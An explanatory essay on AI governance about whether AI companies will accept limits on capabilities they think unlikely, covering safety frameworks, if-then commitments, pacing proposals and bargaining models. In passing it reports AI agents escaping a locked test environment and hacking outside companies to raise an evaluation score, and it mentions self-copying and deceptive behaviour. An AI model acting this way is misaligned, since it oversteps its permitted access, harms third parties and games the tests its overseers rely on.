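# The window for getting AI companies to limit capabilities they think unlikely

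## What is being asked of AI companies, and when

On September 19, 2023, Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, publicly promised to stop training more powerful models (the trained systems that chatbots run on) if its safety measures fell behind them. The promise is central to its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which sorted models into AI Safety Levels and attached precautions to each. The levels were loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Level 2 covered the models of the day. Level 3 would start with a model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophe through misuse, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon, or that showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. By catastrophe Anthropic meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds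 of billions of dollars in damage. It had tested a model similar to Claude 2, its model at the time, and put it below level 3.

The promise to pause required little immediate change from Anthropic, whose announcement assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or disrupt its products. But Anthropic expected the level 3 rules to be hard to meet and thought they might constrain it within a year or two. The promise was less specific about level 4, the more remote danger. Anthropic left that level undefined as "too far from present systems" and offered only a guess, labeled speculative, that it might involve AI becoming the main source of national security risk in an area such as cyberattacks, a model that could survive and spread in the real world, or one that could do AI research by itself. The general promise to pause covered level 4 too, but Anthropic's only specific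 commitment on that level was to define it before training a level 3 model.

Some people who work on AI policy conclude from cases like this that companies will agree to limit a capability while they think it is remote, because they don't expect to be giving anything up. Once the capability looks near and valuable, on this view, they will no longer agree. The claim has no single author or agreed name.

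A limit here is a promise or rule not to build, train for or release a capability, either outright or until stated safeguards exist. The acceptance window is the period in which a company would agree to a given limit, not how long the limit then lasts. The window depends on both the company and the limit, since a company that would readily promise to run tests may never have been willing to promise a ban.

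### What makes a capability speculative

A speculative capability is something an AI system might one day do, but which the company being asked to limit it thinks unlikely or far off. The definition depends on what the company believes at the time, because the claim is about what companies will sign, and a company will sign just as readily if its belief later proves wrong. The same capability can therefore be speculative at one company and planned at another.

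Outsiders have difficulty telling what AI companies believe, because they mostly have to work from what the companies choose to publish. In the autumn of 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

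Even so, the public record shows some capabilities ceasing to be speculative, such as autonomous hacking of company networks. In 2023 Anthropic's guess at level 4 included a world in which security professionals would mainly mean attacks that used AI when they talked about cyberattacks. *How good is Mythos?* recounts that in 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of a simulated network attack in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI could no longer call the capability speculative after July 21 of that year, when it disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

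Automated AI research followed the same course, though no single event marked the change. Anthropic's 2023 guess at level 4 had included it too. The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which can then do better research. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the relevant threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". By June Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, Fortune (2026) reported. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter stating that those companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026) reprints the text and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both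 endorsed it. Less than three years earlier, Anthropic had included the same capability only as a guess. In November METR assessed that Anthropic was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly everything, is the most speculative of these examples. Anthropic's 2023 table of safety levels has only an ellipsis in the row for level 5 and above, and even its imagined level 4 system would beat the best humans only in some areas. A year later, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) kept mostly to abilities that at least some humans already have, to avoid "entirely speculative scenarios" about AI that can affect the world in arbitrary ways. AI companies may not think superintelligence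 unlikely for much longer. Scientific American reported that by June 2026 Anthropic was warning that AI systems might be close to designing and building their own successors, and a company that believes this has much less reason to think superintelligence remote.

### Kinds of limit

The bluntest request is an outright ban, under which a company does not build the capability, whatever safeguards it has. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, requested a temporary version in an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. Companies did not heed it, as the institute's *Statement* (2026) acknowledges. Six months after the letter, Anthropic volunteered a conditional pause. Conditions probably make a promise easier to give, but these two cases are thin evidence for that, because the institute was an outsider asking every company to stop at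 once, whereas Anthropic wrote its own conditions.

A company can also promise that if it ever develops a capability, it will share the gains or hand over control. For example, it might pledge to give away profits above some enormous sum, or to put a sufficiently powerful system under a public body. Such a promise doesn't stop the company from building the capability, so it is a limit only in a loose sense. It belongs here because the company is again agreeing to give up something it may not expect to have.

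Then there are speed limits. The usual word in 2026 is pacing: deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the most concrete proposal. He is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he wants to track progress by how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th token (a word or piece of a word) in a text of *N* tokens, its loss is

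L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. Lower is better for both. Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a concrete milestone. He expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, and he admits that he does not know what they will be. A company that accepted such a limit would be restraining capabilities that nobody has yet named.

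The measure has problems. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their per-token perplexity. Suppose one company splits a passage into 100 tokens and another splits it into 125. If their models predict the whole passage equally well, the second company's loss per token is a fifth lower, and its model looks closer to the limit than it is. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's loss curve in reply, but warned that loss has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve science problems and write code, so two models with the same loss can differ a good deal in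 ability.

### How an if-then commitment works

Most of the commitments companies have signed are instead if-then commitments, which say that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguards Y in place or stop. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire. A company's published document of thresholds and safeguards is its safety framework. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, stresses that developers specify in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards.

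Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, gives an example in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. His threshold is a model that can advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Two safeguards then become compulsory. The company may release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Both are needed because users find wordings that get around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who holds the weights can undo that training altogether. A company that cannot provide both safeguards should not release the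 model or even keep it. In practice this means pausing development at the first warning signs, because a company that waits for proof will already be storing the dangerous model.

Because a company can locate a dangerous level of capability only by testing, Anthropic planned in 2023 to leave a buffer. It would test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power used in training with credit for better methods. It aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger them at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that fell just short of triggering one test would be tested again by the time its effective compute had grown fourfold, when it should still be short of the danger. Under the plan, if a model triggers a test and the next level's safeguards are ready, training continues.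 If not, Anthropic pauses and investigates. Anthropic itself then judges whether the test was too cautious, in which case it can write a new one and continue training, or whether the danger is close, in which case it waits for the safeguards.

Frameworks differ in how much they specify in advance. According to Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer, OpenAI's early version allowed the company to release only models that rated "medium" or lower after safeguards, and to develop further only those that rated "high" or lower. Google DeepMind's first version named thresholds but let the company choose the safeguards case by case, which committed it to little more than thinking carefully about safeguards once a model reached a threshold.

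One of Karnofsky's criteria for a good threshold is that the capability "might emerge relatively soon". So if-then commitments were never mainly meant for the most remote possibilities, and we can't tell from a company's willingness to sign one how it would respond to a request about superintelligence.

### Agreeing, keeping and being right to ask

People debating the acceptance window often conflate three questions: whether a company will agree to a limit, whether it will keep the promise, and whether the limit is good.

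Anthropic's 2023 policy is evidence about whether companies will agree to limits, but it covers only one company, which had its own reasons. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls the commitment to pause perhaps the "most notable aspect" of the policy. A company gets some credit for a promise it shows off like this, so how little the promise demanded may not fully explain why Anthropic made it.

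Whether a company keeps its promise depends on what happens later, when both the threshold and its rivals are close. The signs at that stage are less encouraging. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Whether a limit is worth having depends on the danger and the remedy, not on whether companies sign it or keep to it. A company could agree at once to a badly drawn limit and honor it for decades because it never restricted anything the company wanted to do. Karnofsky's standard is that safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cause, counting the benefits that people lose through delay. He looked for threats with a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more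 than $10 billion. He also observed that companies had published their thresholds with little explanation of how they chose them.

There are roughly three positions on when to ask. Some advocates want to ask early, while companies doubt the danger and so find it easier to agree. Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (October 2023) made a version of this argument, saying that even people who find the risks "far off, farfetched or ridiculous" should be able to support a pause that takes effect only under stated conditions. Skeptics reply that a company that signs because the promise doesn't yet constrain it will drop the promise once it does. Others think companies accept serious limits only once they can see the danger, and they can point to the employees' letter of July 2026, which Fortune (2026) noted followed the Hugging Face break-in.

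## The case for asking early

People who want to ask early have two reasons to expect companies to agree to more now than later. A company seems to give up almost nothing by promising to limit a capability it doesn't expect to build. And as long as nobody knows which company or country will pull ahead, each has a selfish interest in rules that would protect it if it lost. The first reason depends on doubt about whether the capability will arrive, and the second on doubt about who will profit from it. Advocates often treat these reasons as one, although a company can lose one kind of doubt while keeping the other.

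### A promise that seems to cost nothing

A little arithmetic, meant only as an illustration, shows how the cost argument works. Suppose that signing a limit brings a company an immediate benefit, *B*, in goodwill from regulators, customers and staff. Let *p* be the company's own estimate of the probability that the capability arrives, *q* the chance that the company would then keep its promise, and *V* what keeping it would cost, mostly in lost profits. A company that cares only about money agrees when

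B > p × q × V

If *B* = $0.2 billion, *V* = $50 billion and *q* = 1, meaning the company is certain to keep its word, the benefit equals the expected cost at *p* = 0.4%. A company that puts the chance at 0.1% expects the promise to cost it $50 million and signs, because the goodwill is worth four times as much. A company that puts the chance at 1% expects to lose $500 million and refuses, though the two companies may have the same values and be looking at the same document. In this model, the acceptance window is the time during which the company's estimate stays below 0.4%.

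A capability can also be speculative because it is far off, and that makes a promise to limit it cheaper too. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year would value a $50 billion cost ten years from now at about $19 billion today, so it would sign at any *p* up to about 1%.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this reasoning to pledges to share gains. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he suggested a ceiling of, say, a trillion dollars a year, with all profits above it going to humanity, an idea that *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) later turned into a legal proposal. Bostrom called such a pledge "substantially costless" because any given company was extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling, and managers and investors ordinarily ignore possibilities that remote. If he was right about managers, companies round a small *p* down to zero instead of multiplying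 it by a large *V*, and the window stays open for longer than the arithmetic suggests.

In 2014, Bostrom also thought it was not too soon for AI researchers to promise to step up their safety work if superintelligence began to look closer. He conceded that pious words would not make a dangerous technology safe, but he hoped that people who said them might gradually come to mean them. Elsewhere in the book, he imagined a project that had spent years and millions on a design and then learned that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He doubted that it would be easy to build an organization willing to scrap its own work because of uncertain evidence. That is another reason to ask before a company has spent the money.

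The weak spot is *q*, the chance a company sees that it would keep its promise. Bostrom noted in passing that the sharing pledges would be a valuable guarantee only "insofar as the commitments could be trusted". In the model, a company is more willing to sign if it is less likely to keep its promise. A company that puts *q* at one in ten will agree at any *p* up to 4%, and one that puts it at one in a hundred will agree up to 40%. If *q* is below 0.4%, the company signs even when it is certain that the capability is coming. So an honest company that doubts the capability and a cynical one that expects it can sign the same limit, and an outsider who sees only the signatures can't tell them apart.

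A penalty would help distinguish a company that intends to keep its promise from one that doesn't. Suppose breaking the promise costs the company $10 billion, through a contract or a fine. A company that fully intends to break its word now expects to pay *p* × $10 billion, and it will refuse at any *p* above 2%. The honest company's expected cost doesn't change, because it never expects to pay the penalty. Someone who asks early can therefore learn more from a company's response to a penalty than from its response to the limit.

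*B* can change too. A company earns goodwill for giving something up only if other people think it matters, and a danger that looks remote to the company often looks remote to everyone else. In the example, a company with *p* at 0.1% would still refuse if the goodwill were worth less than $50 million. For a similar reason, Bostrom thought it would be hard to set up any formal worldwide collaboration until many more people had recognized the prospect of superintelligence.

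The argument for asking while the company expects to give up little also depends on the company being more skeptical than the advocate. An advocate who agreed that the capability had a 0.1% chance of emerging might still want the promise, if the harm would be enormous and fall mostly on other people. But she would have much less reason to hurry, because she would think the company's estimate will probably never rise. An advocate has more reason to hurry if she thinks the chance is more like 20% and the company will soon find this out. She would then think the company is underestimating, by a factor of 200, how much it should expect to give up. But every good argument she makes that the capability is near also gives the company reason to expect a greater sacrifice.

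### Getting believers and doubters to sign the same promise

In his Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, Karnofsky describes a commitment on weapons advice as a compromise between people who think the capability could emerge imminently and people who think it may never emerge. The first group expects the commitment to produce real safeguards soon, while the second expects it to amount to little more than running tests. Both can agree to it without settling when the capability will emerge, if ever, which matters because, as he notes, people are polarized over whether major AI risks are imminent.

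METR, then called ARC Evals, made the same pitch when it introduced the idea in September 2023. ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* called such policies a "pragmatic middle ground", and METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) used the phrase "broad appeal". The pitch seems to have worked, at least for getting signatures. By the time of Karnofsky's primer, sixteen companies had announced that they intended to have safety frameworks by an AI summit in France in 2025. But a doubter could sign while expecting to do little beyond testing, so we can't tell from the signatures how many of the sixteen would have accepted a pause.

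Karnofsky wrote in the primer that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments could include a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its limit if rivals go ahead without one. He also laid out a rough schedule for replacing voluntary commitments with something stronger. More institutions would publish commitments over the next year or two, while companies learned which tests and safeguards were practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would follow. Policymakers could then write regulations based on what had worked, conceivably as soon as about two years after the primer, which would have been about now.

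This is probably the best reply to the worry about a low *q*. An early promise only has to last until a law replaces it, not until it becomes burdensome. While it lasts, it gives companies a reason to build tests and safeguards that a law could later require. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, adds that one of the original goals was to make companies work urgently on safeguards, because they would be embarrassed to fall short of a standard they had set for themselves. He notes that the commitments don't have to be ironclad for this to work.

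The strength of this reply depends on the prospects for a law, and Karnofsky's later assessment is discouraging. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that political will to slow AI down as needed for safety had fallen well short of what he had hoped, and that some of the project's founding hopes now looked untenable. He thought this was an even bigger setback for movements that want an immediate pause. By then he had also backed Anthropic's decision to abandon many of its specific commitments, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

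### Not knowing who will win

The other reason for asking early works even if everyone is sure that the capability is coming. Its clearest statement is Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from a research group that studies how to prepare for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up research so much that a century of progress might take less than a decade. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds.)

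Forethought imagines the United States and China before such a period. Without an agreement, one of them will gain a decisive lead and control 10,000 units of resources, while the other falls to 1 unit. Each thinks it has an even chance of winning. Alternatively, they can agree beforehand to take 5,000 units each.

On average, the two options give almost exactly the same amount. But the model assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much to it as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Economists call this log utility. On this scale, 10,000 units have a value of 4 (the number of zeros) and 1 unit has a value of 0, so an even chance of each has a value of 2. A guaranteed 100 units also has a value of 2. Each power should therefore prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, and the even split gives it 5,000.

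The same calculation works for other odds. Let *p* now be the chance that the US wins. The gamble is then worth 10^(4*p*) units to the US and 10^(4(1−*p*)) units to China, and neither will accept less than its amount in a deal. The joint gain from agreeing is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets its minimum.

| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Joint gain |
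|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 75% | 1,000 | 10 | 8,990 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries would accept an even split only while *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, the favorite would rather take its chances than accept 5,000 units. Some deal is still possible unless one side is certain to win, but if the US had a 99% chance of winning, it would insist on at least 91% of the total, and China would accept as little as about 0.01%.

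Forethought also argues that the joint gain shrinks on average over time, whatever the odds are today. If both powers forecast sensibly from the same information, neither can expect its estimate to move in a particular direction, because it would already have adjusted for that. News will still change the odds, and the joint gain falls more when they become more lopsided than it rises when they become more even. Suppose the American chance is 90% today and next year's news will move it to either 81% or 99%, with equal probability. The average chance is still 90%, but the joint gain will be either 8,256 or 879 units, which averages 4,568, down from 6,016 today.

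In this model, there are 10,000 units to divide whether the two powers deal now or later, but waiting brings the favorite closer to being able to take them without a deal. So the favorite may want to wait. If the two powers always divided the joint gain equally, the US in this example would get about 6,990 units by dealing today and an average of about 7,710 by dealing next year. China could remove the US's reason to wait by offering it 7,710 units now. The US would then get its expected amount for certain, and China would keep 2,290 units instead of facing an even chance of about 440 or 4,130. With log utility, both prefer the certainty. This is why Forethought concludes that two rational powers should make the deal as early as they can, even if one is already well ahead.

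The two powers in this story agree about the odds throughout, so neither has to be wrong, and they gain only because they dislike risk. The cost argument, by contrast, works only on a company that doubts what the advocate believes. As long as the news doesn't reveal who will win, an advocate who relies on Forethought's reasoning can therefore tell a company everything she knows about how near and how dangerous the capability is, and doing so may even strengthen her case.

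Bostrom had made the same point in words in 2014. He recommended collaborating as early as possible, to take advantage of a "veil of ignorance" over which project would reach superintelligence first. (The phrase is best known from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their own place in it.) As superintelligence gets closer, Bostrom argued, it becomes harder to persuade the front-runner that sharing is in its own interest. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that both the US and China should prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of it. With Forethought's numbers, the gamble would be worth about 6 units and the guarantee 2,000.

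### From countries to companies

Forethought says its reasoning could apply to companies too. AI companies might agree, for instance, that the first of them to automate AI research must hold back until it meets a safety standard, or must share its gains. That rule would place a heavy burden on the leader and protect everyone else. Companies might all accept it while they can't tell which of them will lead, but one that was clearly ahead probably would not.

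The fit is looser than it looks, though, because the result depends heavily on dislike of risk. If the two powers cared only about the average number of units, the gamble and the even split would be equally good, and there would be no gain to share. A milder dislike of risk falls in between. In a smaller example, Forethought values resources by their square root. With the same stakes of 10,000 and 1, that would make the even gamble worth about 2,550 units, far more than 100 but well short of 5,000. AI companies may dislike risk only mildly. An investor with shares in several of them has already spread the risk of backing the wrong one, and so has less use for an agreement that does the same. Governments can't diversify in this way, and neither can a founder whose fortune and reputation depend on one company, although people who start AI companies may not be especially averse to risk.

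Enforcement is the larger difficulty. Once a party is confident that it could take nearly everything by breaking the deal, it has a strong selfish reason to do so, and threats to its reputation matter little. Forethought suggests that the powers could grow in proportion, watching each other and retaliating against small violations, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win through a single betrayal. But monitoring may be hard if the decisive technology is easy to build in secret. Forethought also suggests that the powers could build AI systems that enforce the terms even against the government that built them, or jointly create a neutral military force controlled by such systems. They could also settle for a more modest deal with an expiry date, though both sides might then race to be stronger when it came up for renewal. Forethought is "fairly unsure" that any of this would work, but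 more hopeful than not.

Readers were less hopeful. One who replied to a shorter version, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that history is full of powerful parties breaking deals they made when they were weaker. In an online reading group on Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence 28*, a participant had made a similar objection to his principle that superintelligence should be for the common good: everyone would support it beforehand, but nobody who gained an advantage would be likely to share. Another reader, in a forum discussion of the same Forethought piece, questioned the aim instead. If the US and China were ever willing to cooperate on superintelligence, this reader would much rather they agreed not to build it until there was broad agreement on how to do so safely. Forethought's deal covers how to divide the gains from superintelligence and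 leaves the race to build it to a separate agreement.

Even with these difficulties, the two arguments can imply different times to ask. By late 2026 the leading companies no longer thought automated AI research unlikely, so it was too late to get them to accept a limit easily on the grounds that they would never reach it. They might still have agreed to one because they didn't know who would get there first.

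### Opportunities that close for other reasons

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some chances to solve these problems will be gone by the time superintelligent AI can help, and not only because the winners will have lost interest in sharing. They were responding to people who would leave most of the problems until then.

Some chances to set limits disappear because early rules set precedents. Countries are now working out norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build later. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and they noted that the last significant one had lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged. They suggest adding a rule that nobody may send missions beyond the solar system without a high degree of international consensus. They think governments might not object to the rule, perhaps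 because hardly anyone in space law is paying attention to such missions. Governments, like AI companies, may accept a limit more readily when they expect to give up little by it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest restrictions on claiming resources in space, including an if-then version that would take effect only once an intelligence explosion had begun or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of the Earth's.

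Other opportunities disappear because institutions are slow. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and even superintelligent help might not speed that up much. Political leaders and chief executives also usually serve for years, so those in charge when the technology arrives may have taken office long before. Even if a company would accept a limit just as readily in five years, there would still be a reason to start now if turning its acceptance into an enforceable rule took six.

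In one of their examples, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that machine learning researchers form a union and refuse to work for any AI company that crosses certain lines. They want this to happen soon, because researchers will lose most of their influence over the companies once AI has automated their work. The employees who signed the open letter of July 2026 warned that their companies might be close to automating that work. If so, a company may come to value its staff's goodwill less, which is part of *B*, at about the same time as its doubts fade.

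MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much of this preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary, whereas waiting for certainty would leave no time to prepare. They compare it to home insurance, which has to be bought before a fire starts. The comparison works well for research, training and draft rules, but less well for an outright ban. An insurance premium is a known and limited cost, but a company that gave up a capability which later proved safe and useful could lose much more, and so could the public.

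### Deciding too soon

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would be making "extremely consequential decisions before we're wise enough". They might later see that they had reasoned badly even given what they knew at the time, which is different from the ordinary regret of someone who buys insurance and never has a fire. Societies don't let children take on debt or get tattoos for a similar reason. Forethought also cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with stock markets, sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Early deals about AI could go the same way if only the wealthy and well connected understood what they were trading.

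Forethought proposes several guardrails. Only parties who could show that they understood the stakes could make a deal. Courts, or a future AI system that both parties had agreed on, could cancel a deal that had clearly been a mistake from the start. A cap would stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their eventual claim on future resources. Society could also restrict what people did with their winnings, for example by forbidding them to build weapons. Forethought admits that none of these guardrails is foolproof and that together they would block some good deals along with the bad ones.

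Forethought designed most of these guardrails for deals between private people, and not all of them suit deals with companies. A test of understanding would weaken the argument that companies will agree early because they expect to give up little. That argument works best on a company that has misjudged what it is signing away. If a regulator first had to make sure the company understood how likely and how valuable the capability was, many promises that had seemed minor would no longer seem so. A test wouldn't weaken a deal that depends on not knowing who will win, because both parties already understand the odds.

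The power to cancel a deal is also both useful and risky. Karnofsky's primer warns that the if-then commitments of 2024 might look ill-conceived after a year or two of learning, so there must be some way to revise them. But a company that can revise a promise on its own can also escape it, and one critic of Anthropic's 2026 changes argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it "can simply change the commitment any time". It would be safer to give the decision to an outsider, as Forethought suggests. The cap may be the easiest guardrail to adapt. A limit that covered only the largest training runs, or that lapsed after five years unless the parties renewed it, would reduce the harm from a foolish promise without letting the company abandon a wise one whenever it became inconvenient.

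## The case that early promises give way

If a company sees a 0.1% chance of a capability worth $50 billion, promising not to build it means giving up an expected $50 million in return for goodwill. That doesn't show the company would give up the full $50 billion if the capability became possible. People who distrust early promises think that whatever made the promise easy to give will also make it easy to drop, because the company never had to decide whether the limit was worth $50 billion.

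### Why sincere promises fail

Economists call the general problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best option when someone makes it but no longer the best when it has to be carried out. The standard account is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who gave the example of a flood plain. A government that wants to keep people from living there announces that it will never build dams or levees to protect them. But if people build houses anyway, the government will prefer protecting the houses to letting them flood. The builders expect this, so they ignore the announcement. This can happen even if nobody lies and the government's values stay the same.

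An AI company may be worse than the builders at predicting its own behavior. If it thinks a capability will almost certainly never arrive, it has little reason to work out what it would do if the capability did arrive. So it can promise limits in good faith without knowing whether it would keep its word.

The economist Thomas Schelling had studied the other half of the problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which is how to make a credible commitment, a promise that other people have reason to believe. He imagined a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to free his victim. The victim promises not to go to the police, but once he is free he will have no reason to keep quiet. Schelling's solution was for the victim to confess to something the kidnapper could use as blackmail, so that the victim would have something to lose by talking. For a similar reason, Schelling thought a company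 benefits when other people can sue it, because few would do business with a company that could break its contracts without penalty.

The cost model from the case for asking early can be extended to the day the capability arrives. By then *p* is 1 and the company has already enjoyed the goodwill it got for signing. What matters now is whether breaking the promise would cost more than keeping it. Let *R* be the damage to the company's reputation, *F* the legal penalty, and *s* the chance that the company would really have to pay that penalty. A company that cares only about money keeps its word when

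R + s × F > V

Suppose *V* is still $50 billion and that breaking the promise would cost $2 billion in lost customers, departing staff and annoyed regulators. With no legal penalty, the company breaks its promise and comes out $48 billion ahead. A $10 billion penalty would have deterred some insincere companies from signing, but it isn't enough to change this decision. A $60 billion penalty is enough if the company is sure it would have to pay, because breaking the promise would then cost $62 billion. But if the company thinks it has only an even chance of having to pay, the expected cost falls to $32 billion and it breaks its promise.

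A penalty large and certain enough to work also changes which companies sign. A company that would otherwise have planned to break its promise now expects to keep it, so, like an honest company, it will sign only if it thinks the capability very unlikely. People who favor asking early can best answer the objection by proposing to ask doubters for a binding promise, since only doubters will expect to give up little by making one.

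Finding a big enough penalty may be hard, though. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, which is a similar problem. One method, which international relations scholars call tying hands, is to raise the future penalty for breaking a commitment, for example by making the commitment in public. The penalty has to exceed what even an aggressive government would expect to gain by breaking its commitment. Otherwise, such a government can pretend to be restrained, wait until it has the advantage and then renege. Patell and Guest add that sums that look enormous today might look trivial after AI has made the economy much larger, and that the people in charge, or their aims, may change in the meantime.

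They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country gained by it. An AI company's customers may well be similarly pleased to get a product the company had promised not to make, in which case *R* might be less than $2 billion. Still, Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible once rivals are unsure what the US can or wants to do, because modest reassurance may then be enough. A company's early promise can likewise be useful even if it isn't certain to hold, as long as people don't rely on it as if it were.

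### Missing tests and arguable triggers

Even a large penalty is useless if nobody can tell whether the company has broken its promise. Tests, inspectors and secure facilities cost money now, and a company that doubts it will need them has little reason to buy them. Outsiders who share its doubts won't press it to pay for them. So the same doubt that makes an early promise easy to get also makes it likely to come with weak verification.

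Good tests are also hard to build in advance. In 2024 Karnofsky pointed out that nobody had yet been able to study an AI system that could seriously help with weapons, and that solid answers might not be available until such systems existed. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), Painter, METR's policy director, worried that companies would publish detailed evaluations that no outside expert read closely. Painter distinguished between a company that reports some exploratory tests and one that gives its model harder and harder tasks until it fails. Only the second company has good evidence that its model is below a threshold.

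That evidence was already getting harder to produce. Painter described a METR study that gave AI models research tasks meant to take experts at top AI companies eight hours. The models did roughly as well as the experts did in two hours. He expected models to master even tasks of this length soon, after which the tasks would no longer show whether a model was safely below the threshold. He suggested that some commitments might need other triggers, such as incident reports or data on how people used AI.

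He did see one way that making a commitment can make it easier to keep. Leaders of an AI company may think of safety and security staff as a nice extra until they realize that missing safeguards could delay the next model. In Painter's experience, companies with if-then commitments put more people and money into this work. If the safeguards are ready when the company reaches the threshold, it doesn't have to pause, and *V* is smaller. The effect may be weaker at small companies. Painter said that a startup of 30 people might have to halt all its research to meet a demanding security standard.

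A company can also avoid keeping a promise by disputing the wording of its trigger. Google DeepMind's first framework included a threshold for models that could fully automate opportunistic cyberattacks on organizations with limited security. Suppose a model breaks into a small hospital's network after an engineer picks the target. A company that wanted to carry on could say that the attack was neither fully automated nor opportunistic because a person chose the hospital, or that the hospital's security was less limited than it looked. The company could make these arguments honestly, because it had no real case to test the words against when it wrote the threshold.

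Some early proposals also included an escape clause. Painter described one for a company that thinks the danger from everyone's AI is already intolerable and that pausing would only make it worse, perhaps because developers in another country already have models that could cause a catastrophe. The company could keep developing its own models, but it would have to notify the authorities, push for government intervention and tell its employees and the public that the danger was now real. Without these duties, the clause would simply let the company continue, and Painter wanted companies to spell them out in more detail.

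Michael Dickens (2025), in *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, proposed checking whether standards had slipped by asking what if-then commitments people might have written in 2020. He argued that companies should now behave as if they had made those commitments. Developers would have promised to pause if AI showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behavior, broke out of containment in a toy example, or became agentic to some degree, meaning that it could pursue a goal on its own. By 2025, he wrote, AI models had done all of these things or come close. He concluded that companies should pause at least until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed and the companies have fully implemented them. He put little weight on whether a model had strictly met a trigger, because he thinks companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

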